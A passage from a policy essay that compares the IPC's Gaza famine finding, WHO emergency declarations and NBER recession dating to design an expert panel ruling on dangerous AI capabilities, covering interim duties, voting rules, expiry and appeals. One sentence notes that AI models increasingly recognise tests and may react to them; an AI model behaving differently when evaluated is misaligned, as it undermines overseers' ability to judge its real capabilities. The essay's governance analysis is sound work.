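The war had prevented any representative survey of malnutrition. Surveyors usually compare children's weight with their height, and the 30% threshold applies to that measure. The committee had only upper-arm measurements of children from screening programmes, for which the IPC's rules set a threshold of 15%. Even when that threshold is passed, analysts must weigh other evidence before choosing the famine level over the one below. The committee considered 15% appropriate because surveys in the Middle East typically found 1.9 times as much malnutrition by weight and height as by arm measurement, and 30% divided by 1.9 is about 16%.

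The committee had no direct measure of the death rate. Gaza's Ministry of Health had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August, and the latest rate was about six a day. The committee inferred that the true rate was above the famine threshold, because the health system had collapsed, many people were dying at home, and official counts left out deaths to which malnutrition had only contributed.

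Israel rejected the finding and demanded that the IPC withdraw the report (Jewish News, *Israel demands retraction of ‘fraudulent’ Gaza famine report*). COGAT (the Israeli body that coordinates government activities in the Palestinian territories) and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the objections in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). They calculated the ratio between the two measures as about 1.3, which would put the arm threshold at 23%. They also said that the full July screening data showed 12.2% malnutrition, and that the committee had relied on a later dataset it hadn't disclosed. They accused the committee of favouring a food survey that gave 36% over one that gave 12%, and said some of its members had publicly taken sides in the conflict. They also argued that a real famine would cause 100 to 200 deaths a day from malnutrition.

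A critic in The Jewish Chronicle accepts that the 15% figure was already in the IPC's 2019 manual but disputes its use in Gaza. Before the war, about 4% of children there counted as malnourished by arm measurement and only 0.8% by weight, the reverse of the pattern the committee assumed. The objection is serious, though a ratio from such low rates may not hold in a severe crisis.

The famine scholar Alex de Waal told the BBC that the thresholds had not changed, and that Israel blocked data collection and then complained about the quality of the data. In December, the IPC Famine Review Committee replied in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) that it had reviewed the data and stood by its finding. It recalculated the ratio from nine surveys and again got 1.9, but acknowledged that other methods would give somewhat different figures.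 It argued that the screening data probably understated malnutrition, because many programmes excluded children already in treatment. It had also used the 15% threshold in all five of its Gaza reviews, four of which had not put malnutrition at the famine level.

That record is good evidence against the charge that the committee picked a threshold to get the result it wanted. It doesn't settle whether 15% was right for Gaza. The inference about deaths is a large one, from six recorded a day to at least 100 by Israel's reckoning, though the two figures don't count the same thing. The rules allow the committee to infer one of the three thresholds only if the evidence on the other two is clear. The dispute over arm measurements therefore matters most, because without them the committee would have had clear evidence only on food.

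### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The IPC had issued several earlier warnings about Gaza. CSIS's *Tracking Gaza’s Descent into Famine* describes one from March 2024, in which the IPC called famine "imminent". Israel points out that the deaths implied by that projection did not occur. The committee answers that a projection is meant to prompt action, so if that action prevents the outcome, the projection should count as effective rather than inaccurate.

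This is reasonable, but it makes warnings hard to evaluate, because a successful warning and a false one can look the same afterwards. An AI panel would have some of this problem. If it declared a crossing and no attack followed after the developer added safeguards, critics would say the danger had never existed. But the panel could test the same model again if the developer had kept a copy, whereas the famine committee can't go back and survey conditions in July 2025.

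The committee also describes a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies worsened malnutrition, a warning followed, more supplies generally came in, and the restrictions returned after a few months. Many things besides the warnings affected supplies. But if the committee is right, a response that depends on public attention can end when that attention fades. This favours duties that stay in force until somebody formally lifts them.

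### Recessions

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. It defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Members look at income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production, and have no fixed rule for weighing them.

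NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists how long the committee has taken to announce the start and end of recessions since 1980. Announcing a start took 4 to 12 months, with an average of about 7, and announcing an end took 8 to 21 months, with an average of 15. In two of the six recessions, those of 1990–91 and 2020, the committee announced the start only after the recession was over.

The NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee waits to announce a recession partly because government statistics change as better data come in. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, it also waits until it is confident that even an immediate recovery would count as a new expansion and not as a continuation of the old one. The economist Jeffrey Frankel writes that the committee's priority is to be definitive, and that plenty of other people are already trying to judge the economy in real time (Frankel).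 Since its creation in 1978, the committee has never had to change a date it announced.

### Pressure, delay and the cost of a middle level

The time each body takes depends on when the clock starts, so the figures below are only a rough comparison.

| | Disease emergency | Famine | US recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A definition in words | Three numerical thresholds | Depth, spread and duration, with no fixed weights |
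| Who makes the finding | WHO's Director-General, with expert advice | IPC analysts and an expert review committee | A committee of economists |
| Time taken | 8 days from the first meeting for COVID-19, 30 for mpox | 18 days from the start of the review for Gaza | 4 to 21 months from the turning point |
| What follows | Temporary recommendations | No automatic duty | No automatic duty |
| Levels | Two since September 2025 | Five phases, with two grades of evidence for famine | One |

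The recession committee can wait because nobody needs its announcement to deal with a recession. The famine committee has no power over the response either, but that did not protect it from opposition. A finding of famine during a war is also an accusation, so the warring parties have strong reasons to fight it. On the day the report came out, the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, told reporters "It is a famine" (United Nations, 2025). The official statement therefore followed the experts' finding by a few hours at most.

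Separating an AI finding from its consequences would therefore probably do little to reduce the pressure. A ruling that a model can attack banks would affect sales, share prices and public opinion even if no law mentioned it. The pressure would be greater if money depended directly on the ruling, as OpenAI's payments to Microsoft once depended on a verdict about AGI. Separation would still let a panel answer the factual question without also having to defend the response, which the members who hesitated over COVID-19 might have found easier.

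A single alarm that brings heavy burdens tends to come late because experts want to be fairly sure before they raise it. Suppose missing a crossing does 90 units of harm, and imposing full duties on a model that hasn't crossed the threshold wastes 10. Full duties then make sense once the probability of a crossing passes 10%, the point at which the expected losses from the two errors are equal. If lighter interim duties are also available, and they waste only 1 unit but prevent half the harm, the best policy is to start interim duties at a probability of about 2% and full duties at about 17%.

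The middle level brings the first action much earlier, but it also delays the full duties, because a model with a 12% chance of having crossed the threshold would now get the lighter ones. If the lighter duties prevented much less than half the harm, people would be less protected at that level than under a single alarm.

A middle level also makes rulings somewhat less clear. "Reasonable evidence" is the lower of the IPC's two grades, yet Fletcher called the report "irrefutable testimony". Israel replied that classifying a famine requires clear evidence of excess deaths, which is true only of the higher grade. Both treated a qualified finding as if it were unqualified. A panel that announced a "provisional crossing" should expect the same, so it would help to give the provisional level its own name and list of duties.

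### Where the comparison with geology fails

Of the three bodies, the recession committee works most like geologists. It dates events after they happen, waits for good data and rarely revises its decisions. That approach is a poor fit for AI, because an AI system can do harm while the experts wait.

Officials first allowed 60 days for the Anthropocene ballot. If a panel had started a 60-day procedure on 6 August 2026, when OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it would have finished on 5 October. By then, Astra had been on sale for a month and OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1. The actual ballot took 124 days from the arrival of the proposal to the close of voting. At that pace, the panel would have ruled on 8 December, after another version, GPT-6.2, had come out in November.

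Developers also keep improving their models while a ruling is pending. By METR's figures, OpenAI's pretraining loss now falls as far in 60 days as it used to in about 14 months. The developer may therefore already be using a considerably better model internally by the time a ruling on the earlier one comes out.

Geologists' evidence is also open, so others eventually find mistakes like the one in the old Welsh quarry. Outsiders can't check a ruling on an unreleased model themselves, so they depend on the panel's word and whatever the developer agrees to publish. The dispute over Gaza shows how quickly a committee loses trust when critics believe it relied on data they haven't seen.

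Finally, unlike rocks, AI models increasingly recognise tests and may react to them. Developers can also retrain a model or change its filters once they know which test a panel will use, so the evidence may no longer describe the product by the time the panel votes.

### Acting before the full ruling

One way to combine speed with care is to impose interim duties quickly and hold a full vote later, much as OpenAI tightened security around Astra before ruling on it. Under WHO's rules, if the Director-General and the affected country can't agree within 48 hours on whether an outbreak is an emergency, the question goes to the expert committee.

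An expert panel could give three on-call members 48 hours to decide whether to impose interim duties, such as tighter security and a delay to any wider release. If each member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, letting any one of them impose the duties would catch 97% of true crossings but also restrict 66% of the models that had not crossed. Requiring two of the three to agree would catch only 78% of true crossings but wrongly restrict only 22% of the other models. The first rule is better if the duties are light and short, and the second if they are burdensome.

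The full panel would then need a deadline, perhaps thirty days, and the law would have to specify what happens if the panel misses it. If the interim duties lapsed, a developer could gain by supplying documents slowly, but if they continued, the panel would have little reason to hurry. A fair compromise would be to let them lapse unless the developer had caused the delay. Members who find restrictions already in place might also simply confirm them, so the three who imposed them should probably not vote on the full ruling.

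Provisional declarations suit cases where the evidence is still incomplete at the deadline. The panel would state how likely it thought a crossing was, what evidence was missing and when it would rule again. But a divided panel might keep renewing a provisional declaration to avoid a hard vote, leaving the developer with duties that nobody had properly justified. Allowing only one extension would prevent this, though it would sometimes force a ruling on poor evidence.

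The panel should also be able to say that it cannot classify a model, as the famine committee did with North Gaza. That is more honest than declaring that the model has not crossed the threshold. The interim duties should then stay in force until better testing is possible, so that a developer does not benefit from withholding evidence.

### Ending a declaration

WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. They can't last beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency declaration. Expiry dates force a regular review and keep emergency measures from becoming permanent through neglect.

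Expiry dates fit AI less well, because a model doesn't lose an ability after three months. The duties attached to a dangerous model could lapse because officials were busy, or because a company had lobbied against renewal. Expiry dates make most sense for interim duties and for rulings that a model has not crossed the threshold, since better tools can make such a ruling out of date. After a full declaration, it would be safer to review the duties every few months and continue them unless the panel voted to end them.

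A panel might withdraw a declaration because it was wrong when made, for instance if the answers to a test had leaked, or because circumstances have changed since. In the invented example of a model that can break into well-defended payment systems, the banks might fix the flaws it relied on. WHO's rules cover changes of this kind. The Director-General consults the affected countries and the committee, then ends an emergency that no longer meets the definition. A panel should announce which of the two reasons applies, because only the first casts doubt on its methods.

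The Gaza case suggests that someone other than the body that made a ruling should examine claims of error. The committee reviewed its own finding and stood by it, which was unlikely to satisfy anyone who already distrusted the committee. For an AI ruling, a separate group could check the data and calculations, then send the case back for a new vote if it found a mistake that could have changed the result. Developers would have a strong incentive to file repeated claims, so the group should accept only those that present new evidence or identify a specific error.

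A panel can lift a security rule in a day, but it can't give a company back the customers it lost during a mistaken six-month ban. It also can't recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already public. Duties that are easy to undo, such as monitoring and restricted access, could therefore begin automatically with an interim ruling. A long ban could wait for the full ruling and a decision by an accountable official. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, the interim duties would have to include holding back the release.
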